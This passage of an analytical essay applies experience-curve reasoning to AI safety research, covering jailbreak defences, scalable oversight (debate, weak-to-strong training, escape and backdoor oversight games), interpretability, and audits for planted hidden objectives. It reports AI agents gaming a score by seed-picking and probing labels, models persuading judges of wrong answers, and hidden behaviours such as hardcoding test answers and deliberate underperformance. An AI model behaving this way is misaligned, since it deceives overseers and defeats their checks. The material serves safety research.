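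The FAR.AI figures show that attackers' skill makes a large difference. About 6% of random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of those that experts assembled from the same set of techniques. Attackers are also automating their work. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

A simple model can show when defenders gain ground. It is an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented except the 7-hour starting point and the 21% growth rate. Let

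T = T₀ · D^a / A^b

where T is the time needed to break a model and T₀ is that time today. D and A are the cumulative efforts of defenders and attackers, both set to 1 today. The exponents a and b measure how much each side gains from its own effort (so b is not Wright's exponent here). If D grows by a factor of G each year and A by a factor of H, then T is multiplied each year by G^a / H^b. Progress stalls when

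a · ln G = b · ln H

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, doubling defence effort doubles the time to break a model, and doubling attack effort cuts that time by 29%.

| Yearly growth in defence effort | Yearly growth in attack effort | Time to break a model after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | None | 18 hours |
| 21% | 21% | 11 hours |
| 21% | 46% | 7 hours |
| 21% | 100% | 3 hours |
| 100% | 100% | 40 hours |

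In the third row, the defenders more than double their total work to date but end up where they started, even though they are still learning as fast as in the first row. If a and b were equal, they would also end up where they started whenever both sides' efforts grew at the same rate, however large those efforts were.

Nordhaus's objection applies to any curve that leaves out the attackers. In the second row, each doubling of defence effort appears to raise the time by 41%, although it actually doubles the time. In the fourth row, each doubling appears to cut the time by 43%.

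Among other simplifications, the model assumes smooth growth, although growth so far has come in jumps. It also treats attackers and defenders as separate, although much attack research is done to help defenders. AISI reports its jailbreaks to the companies, and OpenAI's testers build up knowledge from one launch to the next. An hour of attack research can therefore raise D as well as A, depending on who learns of the result first.

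Researchers could estimate the two exponents separately by holding either the attacker or the safeguard constant. To measure defenders' learning, they could keep one automated attacker unchanged and have it start a fresh search against each new safeguard. Human experts can't start fresh because they remember what worked last time. To measure attackers' learning, researchers could keep an old safeguard running and have each year's best attackers try to break it. If a safeguard that took 7 hours to break in 2025 took 2 hours a year later, defenders would have needed to make it 3.5 times harder to break to keep the time at 7 hours.

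## Oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors

Oversight methods have to keep up with AI systems that companies regularly replace with more capable ones, just as jailbreak safeguards have to keep up with attackers. Researchers have good ways of measuring whether a weak supervisor can oversee a strong system, but they have rarely repeated the same test. The nearest thing to an experience curve comes from 2026 experiments in which AI agents did the oversight research.

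### Correct verdicts and recovered performance

Researchers measure supervision accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, on questions whose answers are known but hidden from the judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. A judge can be right without any help, so researchers compare debate with the judge answering alone. Many also compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, often a wrong one, and the judge hears no opposing argument.

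Training needs a different measure. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model to stand in for human supervisors. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

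PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60%, the student 81% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 21/30, or 0.7. A student that only matched its supervisor would score 0. For an experience curve, the failure rate would be the unrecovered share, 0.3 here.

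PGR is unreliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is small. In one test in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the supervisor solved 11.4% of 500 maths problems and the ceiling model solved 19.6%. The gap was only 8.2 points, so sampling error in the student's score (about 1.6 points) moves PGR by about 0.2.

### Success at a given capability gap

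*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies how oversight depends on the difference in capability between a supervisor and the system it oversees. Language models played four games between a supervisor, called the Guard, and a typically more capable opponent, called the Houdini.

- In Mafia, five villagers (Guards) talk and vote to identify a secret Mafia member (the Houdini).
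- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers and the Guard decides who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, the Guard tries to stop it, and another model decides what happens.

Each model received two Elo scores per game, one for each role. Elo scores come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning:

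P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

G and H are the two players' scores in that game. A Guard has a 50% chance of winning against an opponent with an equal score, 36% against one scoring 100 points higher and 9% against one scoring 400 points higher.

Engels and colleagues then compared these scores with each model's general capability, measured by Chatbot Arena ratings, another Elo scale based on which model's answers people prefer. The last column below gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general capability.

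| Game | Guard's score as capability rises | Houdini's score as capability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than the Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Stays level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly stays level | 9.4% |

The Debate result is less impressive than it looks because a judge who guesses is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

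These percentages come from the fitted lines and assume the best use of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one, and so on. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to work, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time all succeed only 51% of the time. The estimated success rates generally fall as the capability gap between the supervisor and the system grows.

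This curve tracks the capability gap, not cumulative effort. All the models played under the same rules, so the oversight method never improved. The study estimates how much harder supervision gets when the opponent is stronger, but not how much another thousand researcher-years would help. To find that out, researchers could hold the gap at 400 points and compare the best methods of 2023, 2025 and 2027.

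### Debate experiments

Irving and two colleagues proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. In the first experiments with QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long texts, people acted as the debaters and the judges, and short debates did not make the judges significantly more accurate.

Results improved once debaters had information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let AI debaters read and quote from a story the judge couldn't see. Debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Verdicts were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped debaters with the right answer more than it helped their opponents.

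But much of this benefit may come from giving judges information they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, including maths, logic and science questions, and debate did better on all of them. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, though, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

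In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems and another criticised its solutions. This form of debate made the judge's verdicts more accurate than consultancy did in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it.

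Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected verdicts from 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. The starting figure is low partly because they arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, a change that could be due to chance.

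Nobody seems to have repeated a debate test unchanged often enough to produce a time series. QuALITY comes closest, with several experiments between 2022 and 2024, but the debaters, judges and rules changed between them. Elasky and colleagues decline to reconcile their results with earlier ones for similar reasons. Human judges' error rate was 12% in 2024 and 42% in 2026, but this doesn't show that debate became more than three times worse, because the people were judging different questions under different conditions.

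Some evidence suggests that better methods do little to improve accuracy when the models stay the same. In the 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues, more rounds of debate, worked examples and other adjustments had little effect on accuracy, while stronger debaters improved it. Elasky and colleagues found that removing the rebuttals did not make verdicts less accurate. So far, refining the debate format seems to have reduced the resources oversight needs more than it has improved the results. Much of the gain in accuracy may come from better base models, which is the outside improvement that Nordhaus warned about.

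Debate may be more useful for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on maths problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to persuade the judge that wrong answers were right, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When another copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

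The paper reports this as 45% of the performance gap recovered, but it measures the gap from the 72.6% result. Burns and colleagues' definition would start from the weak supervisor's accuracy, 66.7%. On that basis, training recovered 76% of the gap with the critic and 56% without it. Anyone building a time series of PGRs would have to check how each study defined the gap. The training also needed a limit on the length of critiques, because in early trials the critic learned to win by writing more.

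### Weak-to-strong training

Burns and colleagues' first results varied by task. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap on language tasks. Typical recovery was only about 10% on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer, and it was near zero on chess puzzles with the weakest supervisors.

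A small change to the training rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the supervisor disagreed. This raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. The models and tasks stayed the same, so the gain came from a better method. But the change helped little or did harm in some other settings, and one improvement isn't enough to estimate a learning rate.

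Later researchers have mostly repeated the set-up with different models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) tests 12 pairs of small open models on 15 of the original language tasks. *EnsemW2S* (2025) compares the original method with a newer one that combines several weak models. The newer method still fell far short of the strong model's full ability when the supervisor learned from easy questions and the strong model had to answer hard ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that another newer method did better than the original on distorted photographs.

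Keeping the 2023 method as a baseline lets each study separate gains due to better methods from gains due to better models. But each study uses its own models and data, so we can't join the comparisons into one series. Rerunning every method published since 2023 on one pair of models would fix that fairly quickly.

### Oversight research by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that held the models and the test constant. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR) for one pair of small models, which had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, shared their findings and received a score for each attempt.

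Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The report's plot of the best score so far against cumulative hours is the closest thing to a controlled experience curve for oversight. Better base models can't explain the improvement, because the supervisor and student models never changed.

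To calculate a learning rate from this result, we need to know how much effort came before it. If we count only the two researchers' week, at eight hours a day, total effort grew from 112 hours to 912, or three doublings. The unrecovered share of the gap fell from 0.77 to 0.03, a fall of 66% per doubling. But the researchers started from published methods. If those took another 10,000 hours to develop, total effort rose by only 8%, and each doubling would have to halve the unrecovered share 43 times to produce the same fall. The experiment shows what 800 hours achieved on this problem, but we can't derive a rate for the whole field from it.

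The plot of best scores keeps only improvements, like the engineer in McNerney and colleagues' trial-and-error model, so it can never go down, and some of its gains will be luck. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked. Some exploited this by retraining with different random starting points and picking the luckiest result. Others worked out the correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but how well the methods work on new problems is a better test of them.

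Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which is about double the human result for code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. Recalculating with the code results lowers the learning rate from 66% to about 11%.

Wen and colleagues tested only one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. (The summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but in the full report it scored 0.78, not 0.97.) The researchers suspect they applied the method poorly. Still, nobody has shown that a method with a near-perfect score on two small models improves oversight of a production model.

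The agents also progressed much faster when Wen and colleagues gave each one a different vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and finished with a PGR a little under triple the human baseline. An hour of agent research is therefore not a constant unit of effort, even when the same model does all the work.

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found better transfer, but on easier problems. It had agents reduce ten known faults with public tests, such as deception and flattery. Their methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to beat the best idea from 28 experienced safety researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and the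 humans couldn't revise their ideas.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. This test is more realistic than one on tiny models, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit, so the score may overstate how well the training works elsewhere.

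In Chen and colleagues' tests, starting the agents from human ideas made no difference. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that people were still pivotal when agents created new benchmarks, particularly in coming up with ideas, and that agents were poor at finding where another agent had cheated. These results suggest that agents need people more for deciding what to measure than for improving a score.

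Much alignment research has no score to improve. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that agents could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments on such problems, even without trying to deceive anyone. They suggest giving agents the records of completed research projects and comparing how agents and people continue the work. Researchers could also use a fixed, secret set of these projects to track progress over several years.

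### When the target moves

Even a good experience curve for oversight methods wouldn't show whether oversight was improving in practice. Suppose a human supervisor and an AI system start with equal Elo scores in some oversight game. If the system gains 100 points a year and better methods add 60 points a year to the supervisor's score (both rates are invented), the supervisor falls 40 points further behind each year.

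| Year | Failures against the original system | Failures against the current system | Failures against the current system with the original methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 41% | 56% | 64% |
| 3 | 26% | 67% | 85% |
| 5 | 15% | 76% | 95% |

By year 5, the methods have cut the supervisor's failure rate against the original system from 50% to 15%. But oversight has still got worse, because the system has improved faster than the methods. The supervisor now fails against the current system 76% of the time, though without the methods it would fail 95% of the time.

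If cumulative research effort grew 21% a year over this period, the results against the original system would imply a learning rate of 58%, while those against the current system would imply that failures rise 36% with each doubling of effort. A funder judging whether research works needs the first figure, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how often oversight fails on that model.

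AI supervisors could help oversight keep up with capability, because they also benefit from better base models. Engels and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on the task. If the supervisor and the system it oversees gained the same amount of general capability, the supervisor's chances would improve in Debate and get worse in Backdoor Code. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will fall behind because feedback on capability is easier to get. The faults in their study show up in quick tests, but harder ones may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each alignment experiment would take longer.

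The amount of work to supervise is growing too. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that people made fewer review comments per line as output grew. They know of no documented case of a leading company using oversight methods like debate in production.

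Accuracy per verdict does not measure how much of the work gets reviewed. Suppose a reviewer reads half of all the work and catches 80% of the mistakes in it, or 40% of all mistakes. If a better method raises the 80% to 90% but leaves the reviewer time to read only a quarter of the work, they catch about 23% of all mistakes.

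## Interpretability

A researcher can correctly explain one small part of a model and still know nothing about the rest, which might produce dangerous behavior. Researchers have also changed several times which parts of a network they try to explain, so published figures for the percentage explained often measure different things.

### What could count as progress

The simplest measure is the number of features found. A feature is a property that shows up in a network's internal activity, such as whether a passage is about the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, Anthropic extracted sets of up to 34 million candidate features from Claude 3 Sonnet, although about 65% of the largest set never became active in its checks. The count is a poor measure because researchers choose the size of the set in advance. It also has no true zero. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*,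 point out that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The salmon comes from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to emotions.)

The share of a model's computation that researchers can explain has a zero and a maximum, but they disagree about what the total is. One Anthropic tool recovers 60% to 80% of the variance in a model's activity at one layer. Another, the Jacobian lens, accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's overall activity, according to a passage that Viswanath quotes. The lens looks only for concepts that the model could put into words, so its lower figure doesn't make it a worse tool.

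Accuracy in predicting behaviour is a better measure, because a wrong explanation should give wrong predictions. But how hard the test is depends on which behaviour the researcher chooses to predict.

Cost per explained feature looks most like Wright's cost per aircraft. Nobody seems to publish it over time, and it could fall just because the AI models that write the explanations get cheaper. An explained feature also may not be useful to anyone, unlike a watt, which is useful to whoever buys it. The cost of finding a planted flaw is therefore closest to a cost per useful unit. To measure this, researchers hide an unwanted behavior in a model and record how much work an auditor needs to find it, using any tools.

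### Sparse autoencoders

Features became the standard unit of analysis because neurons, the network's individual computing units, seemed too hard to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate the concepts.

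1. Researchers run the language model on a lot of text and record its activations at one layer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), these are a list of several thousand numbers, x.
2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, f, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry is a candidate feature.
3. A decoder multiplies each active feature by its own fixed pattern and adds the patterns together. The result, x̂, is a reconstruction of x.
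4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σf. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them.
5. A person or an AI model reads the passages where a feature is most active and names it. Turning the feature up or down should then change the model's output in the way the name suggests.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that reconstruction error fell along a power law as they added features and compute, up to 16 million features for GPT-4. Anthropic found similar power laws for Claude 3 Sonnet. These scaling laws don't show how fast researchers were learning.

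The reconstructions were also worse than they looked from the error figures. When researchers put x̂ into the language model in place of x, the model got worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that it usually became only as good as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Papers mostly reported the damage on a linear scale, which made it look small. Bushnaq notes that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0.

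Lower error does not necessarily make the features more useful. Missing a rare concept adds almost nothing to the average error, even if an auditor needs that concept. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Anthropic found features for only about 60% of them in its largest set. Researchers can also lower the error by letting more features be active at once, but they then have more features to interpret for each input.

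Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and published the negative results in March 2025. They compared the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on kinds of message missing from its training data. No single feature worked well. A combination of about 20 did well on familiar kinds of message but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

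SAEBench, a benchmark from the same month, compared more than 200 autoencoders on eight measures. Better scores on the usual measures, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably lead to better performance on practical tasks. One design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, scored slightly worse on the usual measures but much better at keeping concepts separate, and its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder. An analyst who tracked only reconstruction error would have recorded this improvement as a slight decline.

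Researchers still disagree about how useful autoencoders are. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) recounts a dispute over steering, which means altering a model's activations to change its behaviour. The AxBench paper found that even simple methods steer better than autoencoders, and another paper replied that autoencoders can outperform those methods. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described autoencoders as a valuable tool in June.

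### The return to neurons

The interpretability company Goodfire has changed its preferred unit twice in under two years. It released autoencoders for two Llama models in January 2025. By March 2026, its researchers were describing in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* a shift from autoencoders to the geometric structure of activations. In October, Goodfire's Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers should go back to neurons.

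Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately and calls them poles. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

Cammarata thinks the field misread the early evidence for superposition. Many neurons that seem to do unrelated jobs began with one job and developed others from it. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Poor network designs and weak tools also made neurons seem to mix unrelated jobs more than they did. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an old image classifier. Cammarata retrained it with later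 design improvements, keeping the size and data the same, and could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer.

Engineers made those design changes to help networks learn, not to make them readable, so the gain in interpretability is another of Nordhaus's outside improvements, and a large one. An analyst who ignored this could treat the unexplained share as a failure rate that fell from 98.3% to about 3% in three years. If cumulative effort grew 21% a year, that would imply an absurd learning rate of over 98%. The models, the AI tools and the threshold for "interpretable" all changed between the two measurements. A year before the first one, in 2022, people who inspected neurons in another set of language models could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 35% of them. Adding that result to the series would make the unexplained share rise from 65% to 98.3% before it fell.

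Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report more direct tests on a different Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in its specialised sub-networks, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron's role. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Predicted activity could also repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron.

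Random text is a fairly easy comparison. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one of the field's original aims was to anticipate harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it, and descriptions based on ordinary text may not achieve that.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic Fellows project published in November, examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. Shone and Dunlap tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though it could still contribute one concept for unrelated reasons. For example, one neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for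 the author of the fourth Gospel. The older approach looked only at what makes a neuron fire, so under it this neuron would seem to represent two unrelated concepts.

Even if neurons are readable, larger models have more of them to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. For Goodfire's model, the share rose from about 8% to 18% when the researchers included a part that Goodfire had left untouched.

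The largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest. If the cost of describing a neuron fell 20% with each doubling of effort, it would take 16 doublings before describing every neuron in the largest model cost the same as describing every neuron in the smallest does today. The cost per model could therefore rise even if the cost per neuron followed a perfect experience curve.

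### What happens to the old effort

When researchers change the unit they analyze, it is unclear how much past work to count as experience. Trained autoencoders are of little use for studying neurons, but methods for naming features, steering models and tracing how one part affects another carry over, as do direct comparisons between neurons and autoencoder features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

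An analyst can handle this by counting only a share of the old effort. Suppose researchers have spent 1,000 researcher-years on autoencoders and 50 on neurons, and that another 100 on neurons halves the failure rate in audits. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Share of autoencoder work counted | Cumulative effort, before and after | Learning rate | Predicted fall from a further 100 researcher-years |
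|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 to 150 | 35% | 28% |
| 20% | 250 to 350 | 76% | 40% |
| All | 1,050 to 1,150 | 99.5% | 47% |

The learning rate varies enormously, but the forecast for the next 100 researcher-years varies much less. A rough guess about the old work might therefore be enough for a short forecast.

Old effort can also regain its value. Cammarata's idea about offshoots first appeared in a little-noticed part of a 2021 paper, before the field moved to autoencoders. An analyst who stopped counting neuron research in 2023 would have had to add it back in 2026.

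### Searching for planted flaws

In a 2025 auditing game, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. People can't replay the game once they know the objective, so researchers now mostly use AI agents as auditors.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and extra training to stop it confessing. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran every audit 16 times, with these average results:

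| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many forced openings to the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools only read outputs and rely on a helper model to write a wide range of prompts. The agent wrote about 70,000 tokens per success with ordinary chat and about 43,000 with the best tool. This comes close to measuring the effort per flaw found, but it leaves out the helper model's work. In a real audit, someone would also have to work out which of the ten guesses was right.

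Tools that read or alter the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the type of model that was easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing. Autoencoders brought little benefit overall, although they helped the agent find a hidden bias against AI regulation, which it found in 8 of 16 audits with them and 1 without. With two of the output-reading tools, the agent found the same bias in 15 of 16 audits.

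The agents often failed to use what the tools showed them. In one case, the model they were examining cheated on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test answers. The autoencoder turned up features about competitive programming, but the agents kept asking generic coding questions. Better agents might therefore raise the score of an old tool, which an analyst could mistake for progress in interpretability.

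How researchers trained the hidden behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest, so a better way of hiding flaws could offset years of progress in finding them.

Two later tools did better in some tests. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used about 600 models with known behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model describe its own behaviours. The AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with this add-on. They report 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses a model's internals, but AuditBench's current figure for its own best tool is 58.0%, so the lead may be only one percentage point. The add-on also reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of responses from two models that had this behaviour, against 15.8% for similar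 models that did not. Ten earlier methods had failed to identify the two models reliably.

The add-on works better on larger models. In a separate test with the same training categories, its accuracy rose from 37.7% on a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% on one with 14 billion. Without the add-on, accuracy stayed under 10% at every size. Some of the add-on's future gains may therefore come from larger models.

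The other tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May, is the one that recovers 60% to 80% of the variance. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. Both improve through training, and the variance recovered grows roughly in line with the logarithm of training steps. (This is a training curve, not an experience curve.)

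Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of its tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective like the one in the 2025 game. An agent that couldn't see the training data found the root cause 12% to 15% of the time with the tool, and under 3% of the time without it, even with other interpretability tools. This is the clearest case of an interpretability tool helping beyond what an auditor could learn from outputs. But an agent that could search the early training data did well without the tool, and no better with it. The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, and some of the text it generates is false.

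Neurons may be a cheaper option because they need no extra training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, though they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

Auditors also need to be monitored, as the cheating in Anthropic's oversight experiment showed. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), GPT-6 Astra looked for planted flaws in medical models using a tool that let it submit inputs and see the predictions. The researchers recorded every call and counted those that tried to look inside the tool instead of querying it.

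### Joining successive methods

Solar manufacturers have changed their cell designs several times since 1976, yet analysts plot all the modules on one experience curve. This works because every design provides watts of capacity, and a buyer can swap one for another. Much of the experience also carries over, because a factory that changes its cells still uses silicon, glass and frames.

A common unit is not enough to justify fitting one experience curve to different technologies. In the 1990s, Nordhaus combined candles, gas lamps and electric bulbs into one price series by measuring the cost of a given amount of light. The series shows how much cheaper light became, but making candles taught people little about making bulbs, so it would be odd to fit Wright's law to the total amount of light ever sold. Ziegler and Trancik were more cautious with batteries and reported cylindrical cells separately,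 even though all the cells in their data were lithium-ion.

Progress in interpretability currently looks like a series of short curves that measure different things. Reconstruction error fell smoothly in 2024 and the share of readable neurons jumped in 2026, but neither measure can be converted into the other. Most of the smooth curves also show the effects of scaling or training rather than experience. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, argues that researchers still need a clearer account of a network's units of computation, and until they have one, the preferred unit may well change again.

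Planted flaws could provide the common unit. But the AuditBench record covers only a few months of 2026, and the best success rate has risen by at most one percentage point, from 58% to 59%, which is too little to fit a curve. Results from other tests don't extend that record. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that theirs aren't directly comparable with earlier results on the same kind of hidden objective, because they used a different agent.

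Researchers could build a proper series by testing the same agent on the same flawed models with the best autoencoder of 2024, then the neuron descriptions of 2026, then each later tool. They would need to keep some of the models secret so that nobody could tune a tool to them. They would also need flaws that are harder to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviours added by narrow training are easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

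## Borrowing a rate from comparable technologies when the record is short

Five data points are too few to estimate a learning rate precisely. The first five tests of the hypothetical safeguard from the curve-fitting example give a best estimate of 43% fewer failures per doubling of effort, but the 95% range runs from 71% fewer to 13% more. Most alignment methods have records about this short, so a forecaster needs a starting assumption, called a prior, about how fast the method will improve. The natural source is a technology with a longer record, but the forecast then depends mostly on which technology the forecaster picks.

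### How much the comparison matters

Even among energy technologies, the rates one could borrow vary widely. *Experience curves for power plant emission control technologies* (Rubin, Yeh and colleagues, 2004) cites reviews that found learning rates from −14% (meaning that costs rose) to 34%, with a median of 16%. Its own estimate for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from coal plant exhaust, is 11%. In *Separating Economies of Scale and Learning Effects in Technology Cost Improvements*, Healey (2015) calculates that French nuclear plants became 28% more expensive with each doubling of capacity.

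A standard way to combine a short record with a prior is to average the two exponents, weighting each by one over its squared standard error:

b = (b₁/s₁² + b₀/s₀²) / (1/s₁² + 1/s₀²)

Here b₁ and s₁ are the exponent and standard error from the new method's own record, which are 0.82 and 0.31 for the safeguard. b₀ is the comparison technology's exponent, and s₀ is how far the new method's exponent might plausibly differ from it. The table uses a guess of 0.15 for s₀ and an assumed growth in effort of 27% a year from the fifth test, when the safeguard failed 18% of the time.

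| Comparison | Its learning rate | Combined learning rate | Failure rate ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 43% | 2.5% |
| Solar modules | 26% | 30% | 5.4% |
| Median energy technology | 16% | 22% | 7.6% |
| Sulphur scrubbers | 11% | 18% | 9.0% |
| French nuclear plants | −28% | −10% | 25% |

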